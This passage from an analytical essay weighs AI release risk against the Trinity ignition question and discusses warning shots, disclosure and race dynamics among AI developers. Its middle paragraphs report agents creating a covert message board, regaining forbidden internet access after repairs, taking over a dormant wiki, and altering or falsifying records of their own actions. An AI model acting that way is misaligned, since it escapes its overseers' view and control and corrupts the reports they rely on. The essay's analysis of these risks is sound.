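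This calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others. In Bostrom's imagined version of Trinity, the 1 per cent chance of ignition reflected ignorance about a fixed fact, so a thousand identical tests would have carried the same 1 per cent risk as one test. Some of the uncertainty about AI may also concern a fixed fact, such as whether a method of control works at all. But a method that works on one model could still fail on a more capable one. If the first release carried a 2 per cent risk and later ones were no riskier, the total risk after 35 releases could be between 2 and 51 per cent, depending on how independent the risks were.

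Repeated tests, unlike the single Trinity test, also let people learn from small failures. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind rely on this when they plan to test each generation of AI before building the next. The attack on Hugging Face gives their plan some support, because OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and made extensive changes.

People still have to recognize a warning. An OpenAI agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. In late May, an internal team noticed activity on the agents' message board and forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Their repairs happened to erase it, but on 8 July agents set up a new one and regained internet access. A security alert finally led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

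Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The attack therefore fits Barry Turner's description of disasters as failures of foresight better than Downer's idea of an epistemic accident, in which engineers had good reason for their mistaken belief. The September escape shows that fixing one set of weaknesses can leave others open.

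Other developers can learn from a warning only if they hear about it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* recounts that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. On 16 September it published six other cases and promised regular reports.

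Gradual development may also give no clear warning if models become better at hiding what they do. The July agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. Zucker and his colleagues at Oak Ridge did not face this problem with their nitrogen target, although they had to allow for impurities in it.

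### What if a rival doesn't wait?

Bostrom regards a race to build superintelligence as a possible Type-2a problem, in which rivalry gives a developer a reason to take a known risk. One careful developer can do little if others rush ahead. In his "easy nukes" story, for example, the United States bans nuclear physics research to hide a simple recipe for a bomb, but scientists in other countries discover the recipe independently.

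OpenAI's rules allow for this pressure. AiNews quotes a clause under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to make rigorous checks first. Even so, a competitor's behaviour could change how much protection OpenAI requires without making its model any safer, whereas the safety factor of air did not depend on what Germany was doing.

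Precautions are also a greater burden for a company that adopts them alone. According to InfoCom, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler doubted whether cutting data centres off from the internet would be worth the burden for one company. He thought research teams would practically have to move into the data centres. OpenAI's stored web pages may reduce that burden. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI was not acting entirely alone.

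Häggström accepts that competition explains why companies take such risks but denies that it excuses them. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. AI developers might gain much more than five minutes, but they risk everybody's life, cannot calculate the probability, and have hardly asked anyone for permission.

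He considers the present risk of human extinction to be well into double-digit percentages. He does not derive that figure, but his argument does not depend on it, because he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. He wants democratic approval, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not require every individual's consent, because one person could then stop any large project.

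Häggström also uses the Manhattan Project as a precedent, but he mistakenly writes that it went ahead with Trinity despite the call for further work in LA-602, a report that came thirteen months after the test. He compares that call with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and also asked for more research. Scientists often end papers with such requests, so the similar wording proves little. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller based their conclusion on a calculation that deliberately overestimated the danger, while OpenAI relied on tests that could have missed an ability.

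The usual defence is that somebody else will build the technology anyway, so a careful company should build it first. Häggström compares this to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who both act selfishly do worse than two who cooperate. He notes that distrust of DeepMind helped inspire OpenAI, and that distrust of OpenAI later led to Anthropic and xAI. A careful company at the front might still do some good, but each founder could make the same claim, and together they created more competitors.

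By September 2026 some of these competitors were calling for a common limit. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* quotes OpenAI's view that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". CNA reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for continuing rapid progress. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's request for mandatory national safety rules. Such rules could make caution less of a competitive disadvantage among American companies, but they would not bind foreign ones.

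Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about foreign competition. In a comment on the "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026, he wrote that American companies could probably coordinate, but that an arms race with China might lead people to take terrible risks. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, saying its scientists thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere but tested the bomb anyway.

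Zhao's version gets both the physics and the decision wrong. The main worry was about nitrogen, and the physicists who did the calculations were satisfied before Trinity that the air would not ignite. His fear is closer to Bostrom's invented case of a known 1 per cent risk.

The real history is still relevant to Zhao's warning, because Compton and Oppenheimer decided to continue in 1942 before the physicists had finished assessing the danger. Häggström responds to arguments about China by saying that its leaders are probably no more eager than American leaders to destroy the world. The two countries could still end up in a race, since both could underestimate the danger or misjudge each other's progress, as the Americans misjudged Germany's.
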